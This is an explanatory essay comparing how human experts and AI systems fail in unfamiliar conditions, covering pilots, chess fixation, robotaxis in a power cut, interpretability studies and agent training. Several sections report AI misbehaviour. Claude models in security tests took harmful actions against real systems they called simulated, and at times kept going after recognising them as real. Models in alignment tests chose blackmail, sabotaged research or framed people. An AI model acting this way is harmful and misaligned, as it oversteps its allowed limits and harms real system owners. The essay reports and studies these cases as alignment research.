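Hindsight makes the right answer look more obvious than it was. Dodge's escape fire now seems brilliant because it saved him, but after the disaster the father of one of the dead men blamed it for trapping the crew. Similarly, readers of the Colgan report know which of the many cockpit readings mattered, but the crew didn't know that when they were preparing to land.

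Memorable cases are also a biased sample. Investigators may never learn what a crew improvised if everyone died, and there is usually no investigation when a crew responds correctly and lands. We know about the Burlington pilots largely because the NTSB was already investigating their airline. Without a count of uninvestigated successes, accident reports can show how expertise fails but not how often.

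### Robotaxis in a power cut

A power cut on 20 December 2025 tested driverless cars in a similar way in real traffic. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that up to 130,000 customers lost power and that videos showed several Waymo robotaxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. The cars seemed unable to handle an intersection where the traffic lights had gone out.

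According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation before it proceeds, and so many did so at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo paused the service and instructed its cars to pull over.

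If this is right, each intersection was a kind of case the system could handle, but it had not faced so many at once. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked well in smaller outages. The physician in the earlier example, who consulted a specialist whenever confidence was low, would have the same problem if every physician in the city called that specialist on the same afternoon, because the specialist could not answer them all.

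Waymo has an interest in presenting the event this way, and it left out the most useful figures, such as how many cars got stuck and for how long. The 7,000 crossings show that the cars could often cope, but not how often they failed. It is also hard to compare the cars cleanly with people, because human drivers were stuck in the gridlock too and police had to direct traffic at some intersections.

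Waymo's main remedy was to send its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. Like the warnings that helped the pilots and computer agents, this information identifies the kind of situation the car is in. It will help in the next power cut, but not necessarily in another event that causes many cars to request help at once.

### Models that took the real world for a simulation

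Whereas the robotaxis asked for too much confirmation, AI models in several security tests carried on when they should have stopped. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examined tests in which Anthropic's Claude models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a configuration error, they did have access, and they took harmful actions against real systems.

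Claude Mythos 5 started in a simulated environment and continued to describe its surroundings as simulated after it had reached the real internet. To find out whether the evidence that it was on real systems was too weak, Anthropic showed each piece separately to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated new evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps. It explained the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% and ignored the question in the rest.

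An unreleased research model showed a smaller gap. It tested at length whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that the internet was a replica. It treated 31% of the evidence from that period as a sign of a real system, while a fresh copy of the model judged 66% of the same evidence that way.

This looks like a person keeping an outdated frame. Like the pilots who expected an illusion, a model that expects a simulation can explain away contrary evidence by treating any realistic detail as a sign of a good simulation. But the pilots had seconds to reconsider, while the models worked for 10 to 34 hours, so lack of time can't explain the models' behavior.

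The comparison with fresh copies probably exaggerates the effect. Anthropic asked the copies directly whether the evidence was real, but the original model had no such prompt. The copies were more like readers of an accident report, who see each clue without the plan and expectations that surrounded it at the time.

Another, less forgiving explanation is that the models were reckless. On this reading, Claude Mythos 5 cared more about finishing its task than about whether the systems were real, and calling them simulated gave it a reason to continue. Anthropic tested this by replaying parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. At one point in the incident, the model acknowledged that its target might be real in about 88% of replays with the clearer signs, up from 11%, but it took the next step towards the harmful action about as often as before. If the only problem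 had been that the model mistook real systems for simulated ones, correcting that mistake should have changed what it did as well as what it said.

The model left its original route only after an unambiguous statement that the system was real, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative instead. It stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of the task's limits came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

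The frame explanation fits the research model better. The model stopped when it recognised the name of a real company, but it did so in only 5.5% of replays from that point. It stopped every time when Anthropic inserted a statement that the company was real into its reasoning. It also gave up the task every time it had an explicit way to do so without penalty soon after its original target had shut down. The frame explanation fits Claude Opus 4.7 least well, because that model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, almost without question, that the company was part of the exercise.

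Anthropic concludes that both biased reasoning and recklessness played a part. The two are hard to separate in people too. Klein and colleagues noticed that fire commanders sometimes keep fighting a fire for too long because they are so intent on putting it out. Such a commander may misjudge the fire, or judge it correctly but be unwilling to give up the building. Asking people afterwards doesn't always reveal which it was, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5's answers about its own beliefs contradicted one another.

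In a simulated version of the Claude Mythos 5 incident, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in roughly 30% of attempts, compared with about 80% for Claude Mythos 5. Each time, the newer models first stated that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the test can't show whether they would have recognised a real situation as real.

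## What happens inside the expert and inside the network

A fixated chess player and a language model that gives the stock answer to an altered riddle make similar mistakes, but possibly for different reasons. Either one may lack the knowledge to do better, or may have it and fail to use it. Scores alone can't show which is true. Researchers also need theories of what practice leaves in memory, and measurements of what happens between the question and the answer.

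### Chunks and templates

Chase and Simon used chunks to explain first how chess masters remember positions and then how they choose moves. In *Expert Memory*, Gobet (1998) explains that when a player looks at the board, memory runs through a branching series of simple tests, such as which piece stands on a certain square. The result of each test determines the next, and the last one leads to a stored chunk. Each test takes about 10 milliseconds, so recognition is almost immediate, while learning a new chunk takes about eight seconds. Many chunks are linked to actions, so recognising a pattern also brings a likely move to mind.

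Experiments with very brief glimpses of a chess position support the claim that recognition is automatic. In a 1973 study by Ellis, players saw eight pieces on a miniature board for 150 milliseconds. The stronger players remembered an average of 6.7 pieces, and the weaker players 4.5.

A 1976 experiment by Charness fits the theory less well. If players hold the chunks they have just recognised in short-term memory, another task should push them out. Charness made players wait 30 seconds before they rebuilt a position, and gave some of them other work in the meantime. Their recall dropped by only 6 to 8%, and even finding the best move in a different position reduced it only slightly.

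Gobet and Simon's template theory explains this by proposing that chunks a player meets very often can grow into templates. A template has a fixed core, such as the pieces that nearly always appear after a particular opening, and slots for details that vary, such as where a knight stands or which plan is suitable. Filling a slot takes a second or less, so a master can store a position in long-term memory as a familiar type with a few added details. This would also explain how masters can rebuild four or five boards after seeing each for a few seconds.

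Both theories predict that practice will usually make experts more flexible, because finer chunks help them notice small differences between positions. Bilalić and colleagues point out that stronger players should therefore be less prone to fixation, which is what they found.

Chess players recall a position less well when researchers shift part of it across the board or show its mirror image, even though many of the pieces attack and defend one another as before. The chunks players remember seem to include exact squares as well as relations between pieces. Such specific knowledge still helps when only one bishop has moved, but it helps less when the whole arrangement is unfamiliar.

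### A race between memories

*Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (Logan, 1988) proposed a simpler account of practice. A child who is learning to add 5 and 3 starts by counting. Each time, memory stores a separate record of the problem and its answer, which Logan calls an instance. When the child meets 5 + 3 again, retrieval of each stored record races against counting, and whichever finishes first can supply the answer. Practice adds more records to the race, so the quickest retrieval tends to finish sooner, even though neither counting nor remembering has to get faster.

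The race between stored records explains why practice helps a lot at first and less later on. For nearly every skill, the time a response takes is roughly *a* + *bN*<sup>−*c*</sup>, where *N* is the number of practice trials, *a* is the fastest possible time, *b* is how much slower than that a beginner is, and *c* is the rate of learning. Logan showed that such a race produces this curve. In his simulations, the general method still finished first in 21% of races after 16 encounters with a problem and in 16% after 32.

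A similar race between two remembered answers shows why the more common one usually comes to mind first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chess player has stored 90 cases of the smothered mate and 10 of the shorter, less familiar mate. Every case has the same 1% chance of coming to mind each second, so the player thinks of the smothered mate first 90% of the time.

Suppose the player keeps looking for eight more seconds, about as long as the players in the real experiment did. The chance of recalling none of the ten cases of the shorter mate is 0.99<sup>10 × 8</sup>, or about 45%, so the player finds the mate 55% of the time. The table compares this player with others who have seen fewer or more cases in the same mix.

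| Stored smothered mates | Stored shorter mates | Smothered mate comes to mind first | Shorter mate comes to mind within eight more seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2 | 90% | 15% |
| 90 | 10 | 90% | 55% |
| 180 | 20 | 90% | 80% |

More practice with the same mix doesn't change which mate the player usually thinks of first, but it makes the player more likely to find the rarer, shorter one before giving up. The real players showed this pattern. All of them noticed the smothered mate first, and stronger players more often went on to find the shorter one. Practice that added only smothered mates would not help players find the shorter mate. With 180 smothered mates and ten shorter ones, the player would think of the smothered mate first 95% of the time, and the chance of finding the shorter one would still be 55%.

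The example assumes that players can keep retrieving ideas after the first one arrives, an assumption Bilalić and colleagues added to Logan's instance theory. Even with this addition, the theory has trouble explaining their experiment on more ordinary positions, where the strongest players often saw the best move first. A race between equally fast cases doesn't explain why the rarer answer would win more often as skill rises, unless stronger players have also stored a different mix of cases. Template theory explains this more easily, because small details of the position can lead directly to the rarer pattern. Instance theory would need a rule that favours the cases most similar to the present one.

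Instance theory also predicts that practice will help little with new problems, because practice adds only records of old ones. Logan cites experiments in which people practised pairing signals with responses. Their practice didn't help when the rule for pairing them changed, even though the signals and responses stayed the same.

Experts can still use the general method, however, just as adults can still add by counting. An expert with no relevant records should therefore do about as well as a beginner, and worse only when the new problem is similar enough to bring back old answers. That would explain why radiologists were no worse than other people at searching ordinary pictures, and why people who had practiced on water jug problems did worse than people who had not.

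### Does knowledge become entrenched?

Another possibility is that experts' general understanding of their field becomes hard to change. Dane (2010), in *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility*, calls this cognitive entrenchment, meaning that a person's schemas for a field have become very stable. A schema is an organised body of knowledge about how a certain kind of thing usually works.

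A 1995 study by Hecht and Proffitt may be an example. They asked people to judge the angle of the water's surface in a tilted container. The surface stays level, but waitresses and bartenders judged it less accurately than people with less experience serving drinks. Hecht and Proffitt suggested that the servers couldn't stop picturing a glass in the way that helps them avoid spills. Bilalić and colleagues object, as they did to the baseball study, that skill at carrying drinks isn't expertise in judging angles.

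Dane argues that entrenchment depends on a person's working environment and focus of attention as well as on expertise, so people can gain expertise without becoming inflexible. Two people with equally long careers could therefore differ greatly in how well they cope with change.

*Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, a study of mathematicians by Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili, provides some indirect support. After the Soviet Union collapsed, some fields of theoretical mathematics began to change much faster than others. Generalists did better where change was slow, but specialists gained an advantage where it sped up. If specialising simply made people rigid, faster change should have hurt the specialists most.

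However, the study did not measure how stable anyone's schemas were. Without such a measure, the idea of entrenchment could be circular in the same way as adaptive expertise. Faster change in mathematics also gave specialists new results to build on, which is very different from making their old methods fail.

### Where fixated players look

Players who missed the shorter mate said they had looked for a better solution. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) tested this claim in *Why good thoughts block better ones* by recording expert players' eye movements. Some saw the position with both mates, and others saw the version in which the smothered mate no longer worked.

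In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) used the recordings to measure how long players looked at two sets of squares. Three squares mattered only for the smothered mate, and four only for the shorter mate. The researchers measured this separately for the first ten seconds, four equal periods after that, and the last five seconds before players announced an answer.

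The players were candidate masters. None of those shown a position with both mates found the shorter one, while all of those shown a position with only the shorter mate found it. After the first group noticed the smothered mate, they said they were searching for alternatives, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in it and spent little time on those needed for the shorter mate. The other group divided their attention evenly at first, then concentrated on the important squares shortly before announcing the solution.

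The comparison between groups makes it unlikely that the smothered mate's squares were just more eye-catching. But gaze is an indirect sign of thought, because a player can look at one square while thinking about another. The eye movements may have been a result of fixation on the mate as well as a cause, because people tend to look at whatever they are already thinking about.

Since everyone who saw both mates failed, this experiment couldn't show whether successful players look at the board differently. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) made that comparison. Experts who chose the best move gradually stopped looking at the familiar one, while others kept looking at it. When the familiar move was a blunder, every expert and most novices avoided it and gradually stopped looking at it. A familiar idea seems to hold attention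 most strongly when it is good enough that the player doesn't have to give it up.

The effect can persist after the idea stops being useful. Bilalić and colleagues report that players who first saw a position with both mates took 78 seconds to find the shorter one after the smothered mate was ruled out. Equally skilled players who started with the version without the smothered mate took 37 seconds.

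These results suggest that the race in the earlier example was unrealistic, because each stored case had the same chance throughout, however long the player had been thinking about the smothered mate. In Logan's theory, attending to something retrieves whatever is linked to it in memory. A player who keeps looking at the smothered mate's squares should therefore keep remembering smothered mates, so eight seconds of searching would help much less than it seems to.

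### A network made of narrow heuristics

Researchers can examine a network more directly than they can examine a chess player, because they can record every number inside it and change some of them to see what happens. One explanation of why networks fail is that they contain only a collection of narrow heuristics. Together, these heuristics produce the right answer in familiar conditions, but in unfamiliar ones too few of them apply, or they produce the wrong answer.

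The best-known evidence comes from a 2024 study by Nikankin and colleagues of how language models do arithmetic. To find which parts of the model mattered for "226 − 68 =", they ran it on an unrelated problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and recorded the activity of one part. Then they copied that activity into the run on the original problem. If this shifted the model's answer, the part was important.

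In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers, roughly 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough to do the arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to simple patterns, such as a range of answers or a certain remainder after division. About 45% of the neurons important for each operation mattered only for that operation. These pattern-based heuristics were already the main source of correct answers early in training, so they did not replace a more general method learned earlier.

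These narrow rules can still apply to problems that look different. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three small Llama 3 models the same arithmetic written as equations, word problems and Python code. The same core group of neurons did the arithmetic in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, the researchers copied these neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected most errors, including more than 97% of those in addition and subtraction.

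The researchers conclude that the failures came from the state of the shared neurons, not from separate machinery for each format. They may be right, but the activity copied from the successful run could have contained the answer, because that run had solved the same problem with the same numbers. If so, the repair doesn't show that the failed run was close to working it out. Much stronger models have also since superseded these three Llama models.

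### An accurate map and a lost position

A network can also contain a good model of its environment and fail to use it. The clearest example is a dispute about a network that learned to navigate Manhattan. In 2024, Vafa and four other researchers trained transformers to predict a taxi's next turn from its starting point, its destination and the turns it had already made. The best model, trained on random routes, chose a legal turn 99% of the time.

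Vafa's team then tried to draw the map that the model's routes implied, and got a tangle of impossible streets. When they forced the taxi off its chosen route three-quarters of the time, the model did much worse. They concluded that the model was very far from having learned the real street map.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the same model and found an accurate map. At any moment, the activity in one layer of the network is a list of 1,600 numbers. For each intersection, the researchers averaged these lists over all the times the taxi was there, then subtracted the overall average to get a pattern for that intersection. By comparing new activity with these patterns, they could identify 99.6% of the intersections at least 90% of the time on routes they hadn't used to find the patterns.

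Being able to read a position from the activity doesn't prove that the network uses it. Beckmann and colleagues therefore replaced the pattern for the taxi's real position with the pattern for another intersection next to the destination. If the network used the map, its next turn should be correct for the new position. This happened in 93% of 200 tests, compared with none when they changed nothing and 8% when they inserted patterns for random intersections. When they activated the pattern for an intersection and then gave the network a turn, the pattern for the correct next intersection was usually the most active.

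### How the network loses its place

The network has to represent 4,516 intersections with only 1,600 numbers, and most of the variation in their patterns lies in just 244 dimensions. The patterns therefore overlap, which is called superposition. A pattern and its closest neighbour are 48 degrees apart on average, whereas patterns with no overlap would be 90 degrees apart.

With an angle of 48 degrees, activating one pattern also activates its neighbour about two-thirds as strongly. Suppose the signal for the taxi's true position has a strength of 100. The neighbour then gets about 67, and random disturbances would have to favour it by more than 33 to make it look like the true position. If the signal weakens to 40, the neighbour gets 27, and a disturbance of just over 13 is enough. (The angle is real, but the strengths are invented.)

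Many of these mix-ups do no harm, because intersections that allow the same turns tend to have similar patterns. If the network confuses two intersections where the taxi can go north or east, its next turn will still be legal. The network also draws on recent positions, so it can recover from a mix-up. An illegal turn becomes likely when the signal gets so weak that the network confuses intersections that allow different turns.

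The tests by Vafa's team created conditions that weaken the signal. Training routes started nine moves from their destination, while test routes started a median of 32 moves away. The worst cases, in which the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination, made up 0.1% of situations in training but 5.4% in the test. Forced detours caused trouble mostly by creating more of these cases, and a single forced turn did no special damage.

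To test this explanation, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the pattern for the taxi's true position after every move. They repeated three tests, including one that measured whether the network treated two routes to the same place as equivalent.

| Test | Original network | With the position signal strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test rides without an illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Successful rides with forced detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
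| Score for treating equivalent routes alike | 0.52 | 0.69 |

The repair removed about two-thirds of the failures on ordinary rides but only about a quarter of those on rides with detours. The researchers also had to supply the correct position, so the result shows that the map is usable when the position is clear, but not that the network could have found its position unaided.

Overlap doesn't explain every error either. In 29% of illegal turns, the strongest competing intersection had almost no overlap with the true one, and the position signal had broken down more generally.

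The original conclusion still holds for other networks. Beckmann and colleagues examined a network of the same size trained on roughly shortest routes instead of random ones. They could reliably identify only 17.1% of intersections from its activity, and it completed just 0.2% of rides with detours. The network trained on random routes had a good map but sometimes lost track of its position, while this one had hardly any map. Both made illegal turns, and the difference between them seems to have come mainly from the routes in their training data.

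### How close are the human parallels?

The arithmetic models' collection of narrow heuristics is most like chunking theory, in which recognising a pattern brings an action to mind. But a chess player can examine the suggested move and reject it, whereas the neurons' small contributions just add up. Instance theory resembles the models less closely, because in that theory one complete memory wins the race to supply the answer, while the models combine many partial rules. A person who retrieves the wrong memory should therefore give an answer that was right for some earlier problem, while a sum of partial rules could produce a number that is in the right range but was never the answer to anything similar.

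Logan's learners also keep the general method they started with. Nikankin and colleagues found no such method behind the heuristics, so the models they studied had nothing to fall back on when the heuristics failed. (Models that write out intermediate steps may have an alternative.)

The taxi network's development has a closer parallel in chunking theory, which describes experts as making finer distinctions with practice. During training, a smaller version of the network first learned which turns were legal, grouping intersections by their exits, and only later learned to tell apart the intersections within a group. But as far as we know, players don't have to fit new chunks into a fixed number of dimensions, and none of the human theories attributes errors to overlap of this kind.

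When it failed, the taxi network was more like the fixated chess players, who could find the shorter mate once the smothered mate was gone. Expert bushfire fighters in a 2000 study by Lewandowsky and Kirsner are an even closer human case. They reversed their predictions of where the fire would go when the researchers put a problem in a different context. They evidently had the relevant knowledge, but the context determined which part of it they used.

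The causes still differ. The chess players' attention stayed on a strong, familiar idea. The taxi network's position signal became too weak to stand out from the others, and the network did not keep returning to the same intersection. This is more like losing one's place than fixating on an idea. A memorised riddle that blocks a simple answer may be a better parallel to fixation, but these experiments did not include measurements inside a model while that was happening.

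The taxi network is also tiny and specialised compared with current language models. It shows that a network can give bad answers despite having good internal knowledge, but not how often large models fail this way. KataGo, for example, could be losing to the cyclic attack because it has no general idea of when a ring of stones is in danger, or because it has one and fails to apply it.

If a hint or warning restores performance, as it did for the computer agents, that is evidence of unused ability, even without inspecting the network's internals. A failed hint is harder to interpret, because the network may lack the knowledge or the hint may not have led the network to use it.

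## Training for unfamiliar conditions

Training has to prepare people and models for changes that nobody can yet warn them about. Researchers have tried two main approaches. One is varied practice, which stops learners from relying on details that would otherwise stay the same. The other is teaching learners why a procedure works, so that they can adapt it when the usual conditions no longer hold.

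Tests can make either approach look more effective than it is, because the new cases may closely resemble those used in training. Suppose a flying school trains pilots on engine failures at ten altitudes and tests them at an eleventh. Pilots who do well have done more than memorise ten cases, but they have still only handled the kind of failure they practised. A jammed rudder would be a better test of whether the training had made them more adaptable.

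### Pilots who didn't know what would fail

A study published in 2018 tested varied practice with 20 airline pilots. They flew a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, a model largely unfamiliar to them. They practised keeping control after an engine or the rudder failed, in 14 short runs that took about half an hour in total.

Ten of the pilots had predictable practice. They knew in advance what would fail and how to respond, and they flew almost identical runs several times before moving to another failure. The other ten alternated between failures, and the timing, the wind and the side of the failure changed from run to run. Before each new pair of runs, they knew only that something would go wrong, and the researchers explained the failure after the first run.

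In the main test, the right engine gradually lost 60% of its thrust during take-off, and later the rudder became much less effective. The pilots had practised these failures separately but not together, and they had to work out for themselves how to land. Below about 80 knots, the aircraft's control surfaces cannot counteract very uneven thrust, so a pilot who adds power as the aircraft slows makes the problem worse. Landing fast, or descending steeply with little power, is safer.

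| Measure | Varied practice | Predictable practice | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | Yes |
| Throttle of the good engine at 80 knots | 19% | 56% | Yes |
| Ease of understanding the failures (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.10 | Yes |
| Surprise (1–5) | 2.50 | 3.10 | Yes |
| Startle (1–5) | 2.10 | 2.65 | No |
| Time to name the engine failure | 22.0 s | 20.5 s | No |
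| Time to name the rudder failure | 10.9 s | 24.1 s | No |
| Time to name a false airspeed reading (separate test) | 118 s | 136 s | No |

Varied practice clearly helped the pilots land. Four of those with predictable practice lost control in the air, and three made a loss of control worse by adding power. It is less clear whether varied practice also helped pilots identify the failures. The gap between the groups looks large for the rudder failure, but only 12 of the 20 pilots named it, so the comparison is weak.

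In the separate test, the airspeed display gradually fell below the true speed, a problem unrelated to uneven thrust. The researchers included this test to check whether the groups differed for reasons other than the practice, but it also gives some idea of whether varied practice has broader benefits. The groups did not differ significantly on any measure. The pilots seem to have become better at managing uneven thrust but not at managing surprises in general, though a modest benefit could go unnoticed in groups this small.

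The main test differed from practice by more than a new altitude, because the pilots faced a combination of failures and a landing problem that they hadn't practised. But it still relied on the principle they had been practising. We can't tell from the experiment which feature of the varied practice mattered, since that group had less warning, more variation and a mixed order all at once. Three pilots in that group had lost control during practice and may have learned from it, although the difference in landings remained significant without them. The test came soon after the practice, so we don't know how long the benefit lasts.

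### Agents trained on altered tasks

Singh and colleagues made a similar comparison with Qwen3-8B, a small language model that is much weaker than most of the agents they evaluated. They first trained it by reinforcement learning on 8,000 ordinary computer tasks. They then trained other copies on the same number of tasks, but half of these were altered so that something a successful solution relied on had changed. In the unpaired version, the altered tasks were unrelated to the ordinary ones, while in the paired version, the model practised the same 4,000 tasks in both their original and altered forms.

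| Training of Qwen3-8B | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Share of original score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 36.3% | 7.1% | 80% |
| Ordinary tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 80% |
| Ordinary tasks only, different method (ECHO) | 68.7% | 26.3% | 62% |
| Half altered tasks, unpaired | 56.2% | 27.6% | 51% |
| Half altered tasks, paired | 59.8% | 29.5% | 51% |

Ordinary training made the model much better at the original tasks but added only four points to its score on the altered ones. The adaptation gap therefore grew from 29 to 46 points, but the model still lost 80% of its original score when the tasks were altered. Training on altered tasks cut that share to about half, and the model remained about as good at the original tasks.

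The result for ECHO complicates the case for varied practice, because the model trained with this method did almost as well on altered tasks without practising any. The title of the paper that introduced ECHO describes it as a way for agents to learn "world models", meaning knowledge of how their environment behaves. If ECHO works because agents gain this knowledge, then knowing the environment better can partly replace practice with changes to it.

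The test tasks didn't appear in training, but the same automated system designed the changes in both, so the model may have learned what this system tends to break. The test therefore resembles the eleventh altitude more than the pilots' main test did. On a second, harder set of tasks, the altered score rose from 2.7% after ordinary training to 4.1% with unpaired tasks and 5.0% with paired ones. Paired training nearly doubled the score, but the model still failed 95% of the time, and the changes again came from the same system. Changes from real software updates, or changes designed independently by people, would be a better test.

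### Naming the purpose of each step

Singh and colleagues had found, when evaluating stronger models, that some agents often noticed a problem without diagnosing it. They therefore asked Qwen3-8B to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Adding this instruction only during testing raised the score of the model trained on paired tasks from 29.5% to 32.6% on altered tasks. Training a copy with the instruction from the start raised the score to 37.9%. That copy also did better on original tasks, at 64.3%, so part of the gain was a general improvement. But its score fell by 41% between original and altered tasks, instead of 51%, so it also adapted somewhat better.

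Rewarding the model for particular sequences of labels added little. Two such rewards raised the altered score by less than one point, and a third, meant to encourage exploration guided by a diagnosis, lowered it to 25.1%. The rewards did change which labels the model used, so a model can evidently learn to write "diagnose" more often without getting better at it.

In *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020) taught 12 airline pilots a procedure called COOL and compared them with 12 who hadn't learned it. The letters stand for calm down (breathe and relax), observe (read out the basic instruments), outline (say what the problem might be) and lead (make a plan and follow it).

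In the test, the pilots flew alone and faced a flap that failed to extend, cargo that slid towards the tail, a false stall warning and a false airspeed reading. The practice session had included none of these problems, though airline training covers three of them. Landman and colleagues scored each pilot on a list of desirable actions. Pilots who used COOL made 59.6% of the desirable decisions, compared with 34.4% in the other group, but both groups scored 50% on diagnosis. The COOL group's advantage was mostly in decisions that help whatever the cause, such as flying higher to leave more room for recovery.

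But pilots who used COOL were worse at the immediate responses that keep an aircraft safe (54.6%, compared with 77.5% for the other pilots). When the cargo slid back, the nose rose violently and the pilot had to bring it down at once. Landman and colleagues had usable recordings of eight COOL pilots who let the nose rise too far. Five of them began reading out instruments before they had recovered, despite instructions to fly the aircraft first. They may have been unusually eager to use the procedure because they knew the experiment was about it.

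Pausing had no comparable drawback for the agents, because a read-only folder stays read-only while the agent labels its next command. An aircraft that is pitching up continues to do so during a pause. Labelling each step may therefore not help AI systems that have to respond quickly, such as driverless cars.

### Teaching exceptions and mistakes

Instructors can warn people about cases where the usual rule fails, instead of varying their practice. Bohle Carbonell and colleagues describe a 2006 study by Neal and others that tried this in training about fires. One group learned to recognise exceptions to the rules of how fires behave, while a control group received no such warnings. The test included some exceptions that shared features with those in training and others with no familiar features.

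The group that had learned about exceptions did better than the control group on the familiar kind but worse on the unfamiliar kind. According to Bohle Carbonell and colleagues, the researchers suggested that trainees who had learned particular warning signs relied on them, and so missed exceptions without those signs. The control group may have thought more about how each case differed from their training. Something similar happened to the chess specialists who rejected a good plan because they had learned an exception to it. If the researchers had tested only the familiar kind of exception, they would have concluded that this training made people more adaptable.

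Studying other people's mistakes had better results. In another 2006 study in the review, trainees who read about fires in which the person in charge made errors were later better at spotting errors in an emergency and proposing workable solutions than trainees whose cases contained no errors. The errors may have helped by showing what each part of a procedure prevents, which is closer to teaching why the procedure works than to adding another rule.

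In a 2008 study by Bell and Kozlowski, people who explored a simulation game for themselves did better on a later, more complex version than people who had followed step-by-step instructions. But a more complex version of the same game is not a very new task. Bohle Carbonell and colleagues note that researchers often measure adaptive expertise this way. Many of the benefits reported in this literature may therefore apply to harder problems rather than unfamiliar ones.

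### Consultants in the restaurant business

The best-known evidence that understanding helps comes from *Deep Processing and Expertise* (Barnett and Koslowski, 1997), which compared how restaurant managers, business consultants, professors of philosophy or social science, and undergraduates answered questions about running an imaginary restaurant. The consultants had no direct experience of restaurants, but they gave better answers than the managers and reasoned more about causes. As a hypothetical example, if a rival opened across the street, a manager might cut prices because that worked last time, while someone reasoning about causes would first ask whether customers were leaving because of the price.

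Barnett and Koslowski suggest that the consultants learned to think this way by working with many kinds of business. In their view, long experience leads to deep understanding only if it varies in ways that matter to the theory. A manager who has run one restaurant for 20 years may have seen thousands of busy evenings but only one kind of business. If this is right, varied practice is one way that people come to understand, so practice and understanding are not rival explanations.

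The two researchers published a fuller account in 2002. According to Bohle Carbonell and colleagues, it found that consulting experience predicted better answers but education didn't, and that the consultants' reasoning explained their advantage. This makes education a less likely explanation. But nobody assigned these people to their careers, so those who became consultants may have been better at such problems from the start. The standard for a good answer also came from two professors of restaurant management, who may have preferred theoretical answers.

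It is also debatable which group faced the less familiar task. The consultants were in an unfamiliar industry, but their job is to analyse other people's businesses and recommend what to do. The managers knew the industry, but most of their work is running a restaurant, not discussing an imaginary one. When Barnett and Koslowski asked about rare events, such as the outbreak of war, the consultants' reasoning about causes declined more than the other groups' did. The ordinary questions may therefore have been a wider sample of problems that consultants already knew how to analyse. The consultants were less likely to reason about causes on the rare questions even though such reasoning still went with better answers, so they hadn't reached the limit of what it could do.

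The other evidence for the value of understanding is less direct. In two simulation studies, people who knew more adapted better, with correlations of 0.41 and 0.46. Bohle Carbonell and colleagues argue that how people organise their knowledge matters even more than how much they have. In one of their examples, a course in engineering ethics, students with more previous education improved less on a problem the class hadn't discussed. The researchers who taught the course blamed years of drills that had linked each type of problem to one solution. But those students may also have had less room to improve, and explaining the difference correctly would require measuring how their knowledge was organised.

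Bohle Carbonell and colleagues conclude that the 21 studies can't establish what causes adaptive expertise, because too few measured people before and after training and included a control group. This conclusion seems too cautious for the studies that compared different kinds of training, but it is right for the workplace surveys. People with supportive managers or more varied experience scored higher on adaptive expertise in those surveys, though adaptable employees may seek out varied work, or get more support because they do well.

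### Teaching a model why

Researchers can give copies of the same AI model different training, which they can't do with people's careers. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues did this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) with alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. They tested the model in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something of this kind in 22% of attempts on average.

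The obvious remedy was to train the model on examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations. The table compares this data with other training data, with amounts given in tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Training data | Approximate amount | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, but the AI also explains its values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
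| More of the same, with explanations | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The difference between the second and third rows is the clearest evidence that reasons matter. Every example in both sets showed an AI resisting temptation, but the examples with explanations were far more effective. The explanations were in the AI's visible answer, not in hidden reasoning.

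The result in the last row is more surprising because the training examples looked much less like the tests than the other examples did. In this dataset, a person could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the AI gave thoughtful advice in conversation, whereas the tests required the AI itself to act, using tools. Yet 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of the closest match. The subject of the conversations doesn't explain this alone, since misbehaviour rose to 19% when Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's published principles for Claude.

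Training on near copies of the tests lowered misbehaviour in the tests but not in separate automated audits, where the model trained on advice did best. Developers who looked only at the tests would have thought they had solved a general problem. Kutasov and colleagues report that this happened to some extent with a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on situations like those in the blackmail test, almost never resorted to blackmail in that test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models.

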